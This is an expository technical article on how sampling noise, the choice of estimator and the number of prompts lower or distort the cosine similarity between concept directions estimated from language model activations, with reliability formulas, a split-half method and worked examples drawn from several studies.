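# Sampling noise, choice of estimator and reliability in the cosine similarity of concept directions

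## Concept directions and the cosine between them

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's activation space along which inputs with some property separate from inputs without it, such as true statements from false ones, pleased messages from annoyed ones, or requests the model refuses from requests it answers. Researchers compute these vectors from a finite set of prompts, often a few hundred, and compare two of them by their cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely their directions match. They often compare the directions for one concept at two depths of the same model, and take a low cosine as a sign that the model represents the concept differently at each depth. This may be correct, but the cosine also depends on how many prompts they used, the formula they used to compute the directions from activations, and whether both directions came from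 the same prompts.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The list then passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a mid-sized model. The list of numbers for one token after one layer is called an activation. A prompt produces an activation for each token at each layer, and many studies of concept directions keep only one token per prompt. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) uses the final token, while *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses the punctuation mark that ends the statement.

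Comparing activations from different layers makes sense because of the way the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, passes information along. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a running vector, the residual stream, which at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. What one layer has written persists unless a later layer actively deletes it. With h₁₀ for the activation after layer 10 and a₁₁, a₁₂ and so on for what the following layers add,

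h₂₀ = h₁₀ + a₁₁ + a₁₂ + … + a₂₀.

Every vector in this sum has the same number of coordinates, from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The seventh coordinate at layer 20, for example, is the seventh coordinate at layer 10 plus what the next ten layers added. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) gives this additive design as the reason one can track a concept's geometry layer by layer.

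The layers share coordinates only as a bookkeeping convention. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. Rotating it, along with all the weights that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. It would also leave cosines unchanged, because every layer would rotate together. However, a later layer need not represent a concept in the same direction as an earlier one. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) finds this already implicit in the tuned lens, which fits a separate translation for each layer because the frame shifts with depth. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) also treats a change of direction across depth as expected. Because a low cosine between distant layers is expected, one that results from a small sample is easy to miss.

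### From contrast pairs to a direction

A concept direction is usually estimated from a set of contrast pairs, each made of two prompts that differ in the concept and as little as possible in anything else. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) pairs a pleased message with an annoyed message on the same topic. For one of their datasets, Marks and Tegmark fill the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" twice for each city, once with the correct country and once with an incorrect one.

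The search for a concept direction rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that language models encode many high-level concepts along straight lines in activation space. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) builds on this hypothesis and also cites work on features that need a more complex, non-linear encoding. Computing a direction does not reveal whether a concept is one of these features, because the line between the means of any two sets of points gives a direction whether or not the model uses it.

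Researchers commonly use three estimators (formulas that compute a direction from a sample). Let μ⁺ be the mean activation of the positive class, μ⁻ that of the negative class, and Σ the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary around their class mean.

- The difference of means is μ⁺ − μ⁻.
- The LDA direction, from linear discriminant analysis, is Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻).
- The logistic-regression direction is the weight vector w that, together with an offset b, minimizes the average over prompts of log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), plus a penalty λ|w|². Here x is a prompt's activation, and y is +1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative.

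The penalty, or regularization, keeps the weights small, and λ sets its strength. Marks and Tegmark prove that the LDA and logistic-regression directions are the same given unlimited data from two Gaussian classes with the same covariance. The difference of means generally points in a different direction because it doesn't correct for other features that vary within the classes.

For contrast pairs, the difference of means equals the average of the differences within pairs, so the result does not depend on which positive prompt is paired with which negative one, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes. Good pairing still helps, because whatever the two prompts share, such as their topic, largely cancels in the subtraction and adds little to the scatter of the differences.

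### The cosine

The cosine of two vectors a and b is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|).

The vectors a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3) have an inner product of 3·4 + 4·3 = 24, and each has length 5, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16°. Doubling b doubles both the inner product and the length of b, so the cosine stays at 0.96. The cosine between a and (4, −3) is 0, a right angle, and the cosine between a and (−3, −4) is −1, meaning they point in opposite directions.

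Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and averaging and subtracting are linear. The difference of means at layer 20 is therefore the difference of means at layer 10 plus the difference between the classes' mean contributions from layers 11 to 20. The cosine between the layer-10 and layer-20 differences is 1 if those contributions have the same mean for both classes or only strengthen the existing difference. It is lower if they add a class difference in another direction, or if they erase part of the existing difference so that the remainder points elsewhere.

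Henry makes comparisons of this kind, computing a difference of means at each layer from the same contrast pairs. Henry reports absolute cosines, so a complete reversal counts as no change, and cautions that "rotation" here means a difference between separate readings rather than an observed motion. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, compute one true–false direction from prompts that instruct the model to be honest and another from prompts that instruct it to lie, and compare the two at the same layer. They track the cosine from layer to layer and keep its sign, so −1 means the directions are opposite. Bertolazzi and colleagues use the cosine to compare two concepts, the logical validity of an argument and the plausibility of a statement.

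### Target direction and estimated direction

Imagine unlimited prompts of the same kind as those in the sample. An estimator would return one fixed vector from them, the target direction, written u at one layer and v at another. From a finite sample it returns an estimated direction, the target plus an error:

û = u + e at the first layer, v̂ = v + f at the second.

We cannot observe the true directions u and v, so a reported cosine compares their estimates, û and v̂. It can be low even when u and v are the same. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, for differences of means, two finite samples that estimate the same underlying direction will generally yield a cosine below 1 because of sampling variability alone.

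A target depends on both the estimator and the population of prompts, so the word "target" should not suggest the model's one true representation of the concept. In the same model, the difference of means and the LDA direction usually have different targets, and statements about cities may have a different target from statements about companies. More data brings each estimate closer to its own target but does not reduce the difference between targets.

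### Random errors in many dimensions

In two dimensions, a random error may push an estimate along the target, against it or sideways. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) shows that two independent random directions in two dimensions are equally likely to form any angle between 0° and 180°. As the number of dimensions p grows, the angle concentrates around 90° with a spread of roughly 1/√p radians. In 4,096 dimensions, a common width for models with seven or eight billion parameters, the spread is 1/64 of a radian, or a little under one degree, and the cosine between two random directions is typically around 0.016 in magnitude.

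The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains the effect with a high-dimensional ball. Whichever direction is chosen as the north pole, almost all of the ball's volume lies close to the equator, where vectors are nearly perpendicular to the pole. By the book's bound, in 4,096 dimensions less than 2 parts in 100 million of the volume lies more than a tenth of the radius from the equator. The pole can be the target direction or the error in another estimate, so an independent random error will be almost perpendicular to both.

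A four-dimensional example shows how estimation error can lower a cosine. Suppose both layers have the same target, (3, 4, 0, 0), of length 5. The error is (0, 0, 5, 0) at one layer and (0, 0, 0, 5) at the other, so the errors are perpendicular to the target and to each other. The estimates are then (3, 4, 5, 0) and (3, 4, 0, 5). Their inner product is 9 + 16 = 25, the same as the target's inner product with itself, but each estimate has length √50, about 7.07. The cosine between the estimates is therefore 25/50 = 0.5, although the cosine between the targets is 1.

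In general the inner product of two estimates expands into four terms,

û·v̂ = u·v + u·f + e·v + e·f,

and with independent errors in many dimensions the last three are small beside the product of the two lengths. The squared length of an estimate is close to |u|² + |e|², since the cross term is small there too. Errors thus leave the top of the fraction nearly alone and enlarge the bottom, which pulls the cosine towards zero from either side. The name for this shrinkage is attenuation, and its size depends on how long the errors are relative to the targets.

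The argument depends on two conditions, and real activations meet neither perfectly. The first is that errors spread over many dimensions. The error in a difference of means scatters the way the activations do, and activations vary far more along some axes than others. The typical cosine therefore depends on an effective number of dimensions, (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²), where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This equals the full number of dimensions when the scatter is equal in all directions. If the scatter is equal over 100 directions and absent elsewhere, the effective number is 100, and two independent errors would typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in magnitude, rather than 0.016.

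The other condition is that the errors are independent, and comparisons across layers usually break it. Henry computes a separate direction for each layer but uses the same prompts for all of them. If the positive prompts in a sample happen to be longer than the negative ones, the imbalance affects the activations at layer 10, and by the addition formula it is still in the stream at layer 20 unless the layers between have removed it. The term e·f is then no longer negligible. Error from a shared sample can raise a cosine as easily as independent error lowers it.

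### Three ways to a cosine of 0.5

Suppose a paper reports a cosine of 0.5 between a model's truth directions at layers 10 and 20. The model may represent truth along a different axis by layer 20, with the two targets 60° apart. Or the targets may be identical and the researchers may have used too few prompts, as in the four-dimensional example, where two noisy copies of one vector had a cosine of 0.5.

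The estimator may also have changed even though the code did not. Suppose the researchers fitted a logistic regression with the same λ at both layers, and activations are several times larger at layer 20 than at layer 10. Larger activations need smaller weights to give the same predictions, so the penalty constrains the fit less at layer 20. A strongly penalized fit lies close to the difference of means, while a weakly penalized one can lie much nearer to the LDA direction. The paper would in effect be comparing two estimators, and the cosine could be 0.5 even if the difference of means and the LDA direction each pointed the same way at both layers.

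Any mixture of the three is possible too, and the figure of 0.5 is the same in every case.

### The sampling unit

Whether a sample of prompts is large enough depends partly on how independent the prompts are. Said and colleagues have 100 contrast pairs for each language, but these cover only 25 topics, with four pairs on each. Messages about the same topic share vocabulary and situations, so their errors tend to be correlated. The 100 pairs are therefore worth somewhere between 25 independent pairs, if the four pairs on a topic always erred in the same way, and 100, if sharing a topic made no difference. When Said and colleagues divide their data to compare one part with another, they keep all four pairs on a topic in the same part.

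The topic is their sampling unit, the thing a researcher resamples or keeps whole in a split. In other data the unit may be a single prompt, a contrast pair, a template or an author, and in the clinical study it is the patient. The right unit is not always available. In Said and colleagues' native-language data, three people per language wrote the messages, each covering a separate block of topics, so a difference between topics may be a difference between writers. The 1,280 syllogisms in Bertolazzi and colleagues' data are built from only ten triples of terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines, so the sample size for anything that depends on the vocabulary is closer to ten.

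The choice of unit also determines the target of the estimate. Resampling cities within Marks and Tegmark's template estimates how stable the direction is for sentences of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]". Adding any number of cities gives no information about how far the direction would move under another wording, because the sample still contains only one template.

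## How sampling noise lowers the cosine between difference-of-means directions

How much sampling noise lowers the cosine at each layer depends on the length of the target direction and the expected squared length of the error. A researcher can estimate both from the activations and then calculate how low the cosine would be even if the two targets were identical.

### The size of the error

The error e in the estimate û = u + e would average to zero over many samples of the same size, because a sample mean has no systematic error. But its squared length |e|² has a positive expected value, which is the noise term T.

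The mean of n independent activations has an expected squared error of tr Σ/n, the variance summed over all coordinates and divided by n. A difference of means subtracts one class mean from another, and the two squared errors add:

T = tr Σ · (1/n⁺ + 1/n⁻).

If the classes have different covariances, T is tr Σ⁺/n⁺ + tr Σ⁻/n⁻. The smaller class limits how far adding prompts to the other class can lower T. With 100 prompts in each class, the bracket (1/n⁺ + 1/n⁻) is 0.02. Raising the negative class to 10,000 prompts only lowers it to 0.0101.

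For contrast pairs, what matters is the scatter of the differences within pairs. With Σ_d for the covariance of those differences and n for the number of pairs,

T = tr Σ_d / n.

Suppose both classes have the same covariance Σ and the two prompts in a pair share a fraction c of their variance. Then tr Σ_d = 2(1 − c) tr Σ, and the noise term T is 1 − c times what the unpaired formula gives, so it is halved when c = 1/2. A researcher who applies the unpaired formula to such pairs gets the right direction but overestimates its error.

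In both formulas, n is the number of independent sampling units. If several pairs share a topic, one can average the differences within each topic, then use the covariance of those averages and take n to be the number of averages.

### From the error to the cosine

The squared length of the estimate is |u|² + 2u·e + |e|². The middle term averages to zero, so the expected squared length is |u|² + T. The inner product of the estimate with its target is |u|² + u·e, which averages to |u|². Dividing by the two lengths gives

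expected cos(û, u) ≈ |u| / √(|u|² + T) = √R, where R = |u|² / (|u|² + T).

R is the reliability of the estimate. When T equals |u|², R is 0.5 and the estimate lies about 45° from its target. Two independent estimates of the same target have an average inner product of |u|², and each has a length near √(|u|² + T). Their expected cosine is therefore about |u|²/(|u|² + T), which is R.

For two different targets u and v with independent errors, the inner product of the estimates averages u·v, and the same division gives

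expected cos(û, v̂) ≈ cos(u, v) · √(R_u R_v).

The factor √(R_u R_v) is the noise ceiling, the cosine we should expect when the targets are identical. A negative cosine shrinks towards zero by the same factor.

The derivation replaces the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages, which needs justifying. *Denoising Cosine Similarity* (Nakagawa, Sanada and colleagues, 2023) gives a proof for noise that is equally strong in every direction. The paper is about training neural networks on noisy images and speech, but its theorem applies to any vector with such noise. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the expected cosine is the inner product of their average unit vectors (estimates rescaled to length 1). With equal noise in every direction, an estimate is as likely to err to one side of the target as to the other, so its average unit vector points exactly along the target,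 with a length k below 1. The expected cosine is therefore exactly cos(u, v) multiplied by the value of k for each estimate. The paper also shows that k approaches c/√(c² + 1) as the number of dimensions grows, where c is the target's length divided by the typical length of the error. Since c² is |u|²/T, this limit is √R.

### An example with two layers

For example, a model might have 4,096 coordinates, each with a within-class variance of 1 at layers 10 and 20. A researcher uses 100 prompts per class at each layer, with different prompts for the two layers so that the errors are independent. The target has length 10 at layer 10 and length 30 at layer 20, and the true cosine between the two targets is 0.80.

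The noise term is 4,096 × (1/100 + 1/100) = 81.9 at both layers. The reliability is 100/181.9 = 0.55 at layer 10 and 900/981.9 = 0.92 at layer 20. The noise ceiling is √(0.55 × 0.92) = 0.71, so the expected cosine is 0.80 × 0.71 = 0.57.

The targets are 37° apart, but the cosine of 0.57 between their estimates corresponds to a turn of 55° between the layers. Even if the targets were identical, the estimates would have a cosine of 0.71, which corresponds to a turn of 45°.

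Repeating the experiment with new prompts would not reveal this error, because every repetition would give a cosine about 0.23 too low. The standard deviation across repetitions would be only about 0.008.

Most of the drop in cosine comes from sampling noise at layer 10, where the target vector is short. Using ten times as many prompts only at layer 10 would raise the expected cosine to 0.74, compared with 0.59 if the extra prompts were used only at layer 20.

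With the same prompts at both layers, shared error could make the cosine higher than the formula predicts.

### When a few coordinates carry most of the variance

The noise term depends only on total variance, but the spread of the cosine also depends on how many coordinates account for most of that variance. *Projected Normal Distribution* (Herrera-Esposito and Burge, 2025) derives the mean of a normally distributed vector after each draw is divided by its length. The formula is exact when the variances are equal. For unequal variances, the paper gives an approximation that corrects the simple ratio.

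Their correction is easiest to read when the target is perpendicular to the high-variance coordinates. It then multiplies √R by roughly

1 + ¾(1 − R)² / p_eff,

where p_eff is the effective number of dimensions. The shift in the mean is thus proportional to 1/p_eff. The random variation in the estimate's length is larger, because it is proportional to 1/√p_eff.

Suppose that in the two-layer example ten coordinates account for half the total variance and the other 4,086 share the rest equally. The total variance is still 4,096, so T, R and the expected cosine from the simple formula do not change, but the effective number of dimensions falls from 4,096 to 40. If both targets are perpendicular to the ten large coordinates, the corrected mean is 0.570 instead of 0.568. The standard deviation of the cosine rises from 0.008 to about 0.043, so a single experiment could easily give 0.52 or 0.62.

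The simple ratio fails when one coordinate holds nearly all the noise. If the error lies along a single axis perpendicular to the target and T equals |u|², √R is 0.71, but the average cosine between estimate and target is 0.79. If the error lies along the target instead, the estimate can be too long or too short but stays on the target's line, so R understates how reliable its direction is. In less extreme cases, where the target lies partly along a high-variance coordinate, the average estimate also tilts slightly away from that coordinate.

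Herrera-Esposito and Burge checked their corrected formula against simulations in 3 to 48 dimensions, with 100 random choices of mean and covariance in each setting. The error fell with the number of dimensions and rose with the noise. In most settings the median relative squared error in the mean was under 1%. Their noisiest setting corresponds to a reliability of about 0.5, so the test does not cover very unreliable directions. Language models have far more dimensions than the simulations, but the effective number of dimensions in their activations may fall within the tested range.

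### Varshney's formula

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, reduces the calculation to one number for classes of equal size. Let σ be the within-class standard deviation of a single coordinate, d the number of coordinates and n the number of prompts per class. The class separation is ρ = |u|/σ, and

κ = nρ²/d.

In these terms T is 2dσ²/n, so |u|²/T is κ/2 and the reliability is

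R = 1/(1 + 2/κ).

Varshney's formula has a 4 in place of the 2 because it describes two halves of the sample. Each half has n/2 prompts per class and twice the noise term, so the expected cosine is 1/(1 + 4/κ). The paper also describes this figure as the agreement between two independent runs, but two runs that each use all n prompts per class agree more closely. At κ = 627, the expected cosine is 0.9937 between halves and 0.9968 between full-size runs. The paper's calculation for 512 prompts per class, at the same separation per coordinate, also gives 0.9968 because each half then has 256 prompts per class, the original sample size.

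Varshney tested the formula by simulating 11 settings with 300 repetitions each. κ ranged from 0.77 to 627, and d took four values between 64 and 4,096. The largest gap between the formula and the average simulated cosine was 0.0015. Two settings had 4,096 coordinates and κ = 12.5, one with 512 prompts per class and a separation of 10, the other with 2,048 prompts per class and a separation of 5. The formula gives 0.7576 for both, and the simulations averaged 0.7579 and 0.7577.

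The spread of the simulated cosines depends on more than κ. Their standard deviation was 0.12 around a mean of 0.16 at κ = 0.77 with 64 coordinates, and 0.02 around a mean of 0.18 at κ = 0.89 with 2,304 coordinates. All 11 settings used noise with the same variance in every coordinate, so the simulations do not show how far dominant coordinates would widen the spread.

A direction can be hard to estimate even when the classes are easy to tell apart. In one setting, with a separation of 3 and equal noise in every coordinate, a classifier using the target direction would label about 93% of inputs correctly. But with 4,096 coordinates and 512 prompts per class, directions estimated from the two halves of the prompts had an average cosine of only 0.22, because small errors in thousands of coordinates add up to a vector longer than the target.

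### Separations measured in a language model

Applying the formula to a real model requires ρ, which Varshney measured in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model with 1,536 coordinates. The positive class was 256 harmful requests from AdvBench, and the negative class was 256 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The last column below gives the result of the full-sample formula for Varshney's values of κ.

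| Layer | ρ | κ | Cosine between halves, measured | R for the full sample, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.3 | 196 | 0.981 | 0.990 |
| 8 | 33.5 | 188 | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| 12 | 32.9 | 180 | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 16 | 61.3 | 627 | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| 20 | 59.0 | 581 | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| 24 | 56.1 | 525 | 0.993 | 0.996 |

The formula for halves matched the measured cosines to within 0.0008 at every layer. Varshney cautions that this does not show that the noise is equal in every coordinate. On real activations, σ² is the average variance per coordinate, so dσ² equals the total variance, tr Σ, even when the variance differs between coordinates. The match does support using total variance to predict the average cosine.

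The separation ρ measures the length of a vector over 1,536 coordinates relative to the scatter of an average coordinate. The scatter along the refusal direction may be much larger, so a separation of 61 does not mean that the classes lie 61 standard deviations apart along that direction. Dividing ρ by √d makes it comparable between models of different widths. For this model, the result ranges from 0.84 to 1.57.

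With 256 prompts per class, these directions are so reliable that attenuation hardly matters. It would matter with 20 per class, because the same separations would give reliabilities of about 0.88 at layers 8 and 12 and 0.96 at layers 16 and 20. If the target never changed and each layer had its own prompts, the expected cosine would be 0.88 between layers 8 and 12 and 0.96 between layers 16 and 20. A plot of these cosines would make the direction look more stable at deeper layers, even though only the separation had changed.

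The separations also depend on the prompts. Varshney found that some of the harmless instructions referred to a missing passage, such as a text to summarize, and repeated the measurement without those prompts. The separation fell from 40.9 to 34.3 at layer 4 but rose from 54.9 to 59.0 at layer 20. Varshney had expected the faulty prompts to lower the measured separation at every layer. A value of ρ from another dataset is therefore only a rough guide, even for the same model and concept.

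### Why the observed length is too large

Substituting |û| for the unknown |u| makes the direction look more reliable than it is, because |û|² already includes the noise term. At layer 10 of the two-layer example, |û|² is about 181.9, so the substitution would give a reliability of 181.9/(181.9 + 81.9) = 0.69 instead of 0.55.

Subtracting the noise term T from |û|² corrects the estimate of |u|². Varshney tested this with 2,048 coordinates and 256 prompts per class, where noise alone contributes 16 to the squared separation. Without the correction, true separations of 3 and 0.5 were estimated as 5.00 and 4.03, so the sixfold difference between them almost vanished. With the correction, the estimates were 2.99 and 0.44.

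The second of these is too low because |û|² − T can be negative. Varshney sets negative values to zero, which happened in 31% of the repetitions with a true separation of 0.5. In the Qwen measurements, the correction made almost no difference, reducing 61.43 to 61.33 at layer 16.

The excess length shrinks as the sample grows. At layer 10 of the example, the estimated direction has a typical length of 13.5 with 100 prompts per class and 10.4 with 1,000. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. As the number of examples grew, steering improved even though the raw differences between positive and negative activations became smaller, which the paper attributes to regression to the mean. Less noise would explain both findings, although the paper does not separate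 it from other causes.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Solving the reliability formula for κ gives κ = 2R/(1 − R). The number of prompts per class is then n = κd/ρ². A reliability of 0.95 requires κ = 38. The separations in the two-layer example are 10 and 30, because the variance of each coordinate is 1.

| Reliability | κ | Prompts per class, layer 10 (ρ = 10) | Prompts per class, layer 20 (ρ = 30) |
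|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 82 | 9 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 330 | 36 |
| 0.90 | 18 | 740 | 82 |
| 0.95 | 38 | 1,560 | 173 |
| 0.99 | 198 | 8,110 | 900 |

A true difference of means that is three times as long needs a ninth as many prompts to estimate its direction equally well. Both layers usually get the same number of prompts, so the layer with the weaker separation should set the sample size. With 1,560 prompts per class at both layers, the expected cosine in the example would be 0.78, close to the true 0.80. For contrast pairs that share half their variance, 780 pairs would give the same expected cosine.

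Estimating the refusal direction in Varshney's model takes far fewer prompts. Varshney measured the peak separation at only one width, so applying it to a model with 4,096 coordinates requires an assumption. A reliability of 0.95 would take about 41 prompts per class if ρ stayed at 61.3, or about 16 if the separation per coordinate stayed the same.

For a new concept, a researcher can run a pilot, estimate |u|² by subtraction and compute n from the estimate, which has its own sampling error. With 100 prompts per class at layer 10 of the example, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 3 around the true value of 100 when all coordinates have the same variance, and about 18 with ten dominant coordinates. In the second case, an estimate one standard deviation too high or too low would give a required sample of roughly 1,320 or 1,900 prompts per class, respectively. Aiming for the upper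 end reduces the risk of collecting too few prompts because the pilot overstated the separation.

### Why convergence curves look better than the reliability

Many researchers choose a sample size by computing a direction from a small subset of their data and checking its cosine with the direction from the full set. This cosine is higher than the reliability because the full-set direction is less noisy than a direction from a second subset would be, and because the full set includes the first subset, so the two directions share some of their error.

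For a subset of m prompts or pairs out of N, the shared error adds T_N to the expected inner product. The expected cosine is then approximately

√((|u|² + T_N) / (|u|² + T_m)),

where T_m and T_N are the noise terms for the two sample sizes. One can solve this for T_m/|u|² and recover the reliability.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tests how many pairs a stable direction requires, using layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets about the behavior and personality of an AI assistant. It compares directions from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs with a reference direction from 500 pairs, repeating each comparison 25 times. For most datasets, the cosine with the reference exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. The thesis concludes that about 150 pairs are enough for a stable direction in most datasets.

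By the formula above, a cosine of 0.9 with the reference at 100 pairs corresponds to a reliability of only 0.76, and a cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs corresponds to a reliability of 0.86. A dataset exactly at the second threshold would need about 460 pairs to reach a reliability of 0.95. Its separation per coordinate, in Varshney's units, would be about 0.29, which is much closer to the weak layer of the two-layer example (0.16) than to the refusal direction in Qwen. The thesis's recommendation may be adequate for steering, but noise would lower the cosine between two directions by 14% if each had a reliability of 0.86.

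The 36 datasets also converged at different rates, and convergence was faster where the differences from individual pairs pointed in more similar directions. This is because the ratio of scatter to target length determines both how far a single pair's difference deviates from the target and how many pairs are needed to average out the error.

Directions for whole languages converge faster. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) computes difference-of-means vectors for 28 languages in six models, with 100 to 1,000 sentences per language. The median cosine between the 100-sentence and 1,000-sentence vectors was at least 0.99 in every model, which corresponds to a reliability of about 0.98. But in Qwen2.5-7B the worst language averaged 0.86 across layers, a reliability of about 0.71. Each smaller sample was the first part of the 1,000 sentences, so these cosines also include shared error.

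The noise can also change with depth within a single model, so a sample that is large enough at one layer may be too small at another. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) computes directions that distinguish Arabic dialects and compares those from smaller samples with a reference from 12,000 examples. They agree closely at the layers used for steering, where 4,000 examples give almost the same direction as 12,000. Agreement is slightly weaker in the earliest layers, and in one of the two models it also fluctuates in the middle layers when the sample is small.

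## Measuring reliability by splitting the data in halves

A researcher can measure reliability by computing the direction twice, from two halves of the data with no prompts in common, and taking the cosine between the results. This works for any estimator that can run on half the data, and it doesn't require estimates of the target's length or the noise term. The formula R = |u|²/(|u|² + T) requires both estimates, and the expression for T holds only for a difference of means.

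### The algorithm

1. Choose the sampling unit, such as a contrast pair or a topic.
2. Shuffle the units and divide them into two equal halves, keeping all the prompts of a unit in the same half.
3. Estimate a direction in each half separately, including any centering, scaling or tuning that the estimator involves.
4. Compute the cosine between the two directions and keep its sign.
5. Repeat with new random divisions and average the cosines. The average is the split-half agreement r.

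The result depends on which split is used, and the choice of a single split is arbitrary. The Personality Project's *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability*, a textbook chapter on psychological tests, describes this problem and gives a formula for the number of possible splits. Ten topics can be split into equal halves in 126 ways, and fifteen into groups of seven and eight in 6,435 ways. Averaging over a hundred random splits removes most of the arbitrariness, but it adds no data, so the spread of the hundred cosines does not measure the uncertainty in r.

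### From half the sample to the whole

The noise term doubles in a half-sample, so the expected cosine between halves is

r = |u|² / (|u|² + 2T).

Solving for the noise gives T/|u|² = (1 − r)/(2r). Substituting this into R = 1/(1 + T/|u|²) gives

R = 2r / (1 + r).

At the weak layer of the two-layer example, |u|² is 100 and T is 81.9, so r = 100/263.8 = 0.38. The formula then gives R = 0.76/1.38 = 0.55, the same reliability calculated earlier from the target length and the noise term. At the stronger layer, r is 0.85 and R is 0.92.

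The same steps give the agreement between two samples that are each k times as large as the ones compared:

r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published in 1910 in consecutive papers in the *British Journal of Psychology*. Spearman had shown in 1904 that measurement error shrinks correlations. They worked with mental tests, where a psychologist scores the same people on two halves of a test, correlates the scores across people, and uses the formula to calculate how reliable the whole test is. For concept directions, prompts replace the test questions and coordinates replace the people. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the formula's use for repeated brain recordings.

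The expected cosine between an estimate and its target is √R, not R. At the weak layer, √R is 0.74. Maier and colleagues cite work showing that neuroscientists often mistake R for √R.

A noise ceiling is too low without the Spearman–Brown correction. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* divides patients into halves and uses the cosine between half-sample directions, rather than 1, as the reference for comparing two directions. If the two directions come from all the patients, the half-sample cosine needs this correction first.

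The formula has no useful meaning when r is negative, which can happen by chance if the direction is very noisy. Studies of brain recordings usually set negative values to zero, but Maier and colleagues show that this biases the estimate upwards when the signal is weak, because it removes errors on only one side. Said and colleagues avoid this bias by leaving R undefined.

### A check on 1,036 concepts

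The derivation assumes that halving the sample doubles the noise term and leaves the target unchanged. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, provide data to test this assumption. They had language models write stories for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception, with 1,000 for each side of a pair. They then computed difference-of-means directions from samples of several sizes in three models with eight or nine billion parameters. The ranges below cover the three models' medians, and the predictions apply the Spearman–Brown formula to the agreement at the smaller size.

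| Stories per class | Measured at the smaller size | Predicted at the larger size | Measured at the larger size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 128 | 0.39–0.47 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 250 to 500 | 0.988–0.990 | 0.994–0.995 | 0.994–0.995 |

The formula holds over a sixteenfold change in sample size. But extrapolating the first row to 250 stories gives only 0.95 to 0.96, compared with 0.988 to 0.990 in the second row. The second row is higher because its samples keep each story together with its opposite, which the generator wrote from the same premise, while the samples in the first row draw the two classes independently. By the formula for contrast pairs, the gap implies that pairing cuts the noise term to about a quarter, so the two stories in a pair share roughly three quarters of their variance.

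A researcher with paired prompts should therefore keep each pair together when splitting the data. Splitting the two classes separately loses the benefit of pairing within each half. It also puts the two prompts of some pairs in different halves, so the content those prompts share enters the two estimates with opposite signs and lowers r further.

Directions converged faster for some concepts than for others, and the order was similar in all three models. Directions converged more slowly when the stories on the two sides used similar words. Truthfulness versus lying was among the slowest 5% of concepts in every model, so a sample that is large enough for one concept may be too small for another in the same model.

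### Sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba

Said and colleagues used split halves to compare how reliable sentiment directions are in different languages. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 (E2B, E4B and 12B) and AfroLlama, a model for African languages. Native speakers wrote the pleased and annoyed messages in Hausa and Yoruba without seeing the English ones.

Said and colleagues used ten of the 25 topics to choose a layer for each model and language, and the other fifteen to measure agreement at that layer. They chose the layer with the highest agreement among those that passed a check on message length. They then split the fifteen topics at random 100 times, each time putting seven topics (28 pairs) in one half and eight (32 pairs) in the other. At the same layer, they also trained a logistic-regression classifier on the first ten topics and tested it on the other fifteen, where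 guessing would be right half the time.

The table shows the results for native text and the final token's activation, with r first and the classifier's accuracy in brackets.

| Model | English | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.85 (0.98) | 0.70 (0.77) | 0.10 (0.63) |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.87 (1.00) | 0.76 (0.81) | 0.40 (0.68) |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.80 (0.99) | 0.60 (0.81) | 0.19 (0.63) |
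| AfroLlama | 0.74 (0.97) | 0.59 (0.87) | 0.33 (0.74) |

Agreement was highest in English and lowest in Yoruba for every model. Said and colleagues repeated the analysis with twenty allocations of topics to selection and evaluation, and the order held in all 77 cases where all three languages had a usable layer. The order therefore does not depend on one allocation, but all twenty reuse the same 25 topics, so the repeats are not a replication on new data.

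The values themselves were less stable. For Yoruba in Gemma 4 E2B, r ranged from −0.12 to 0.28 across allocations. Averaging the activations of all tokens, instead of using only the final token's, gave r = 0.47 for English in Gemma 4 12B under the main allocation. That was the lowest of twenty values, which had a median of 0.72.

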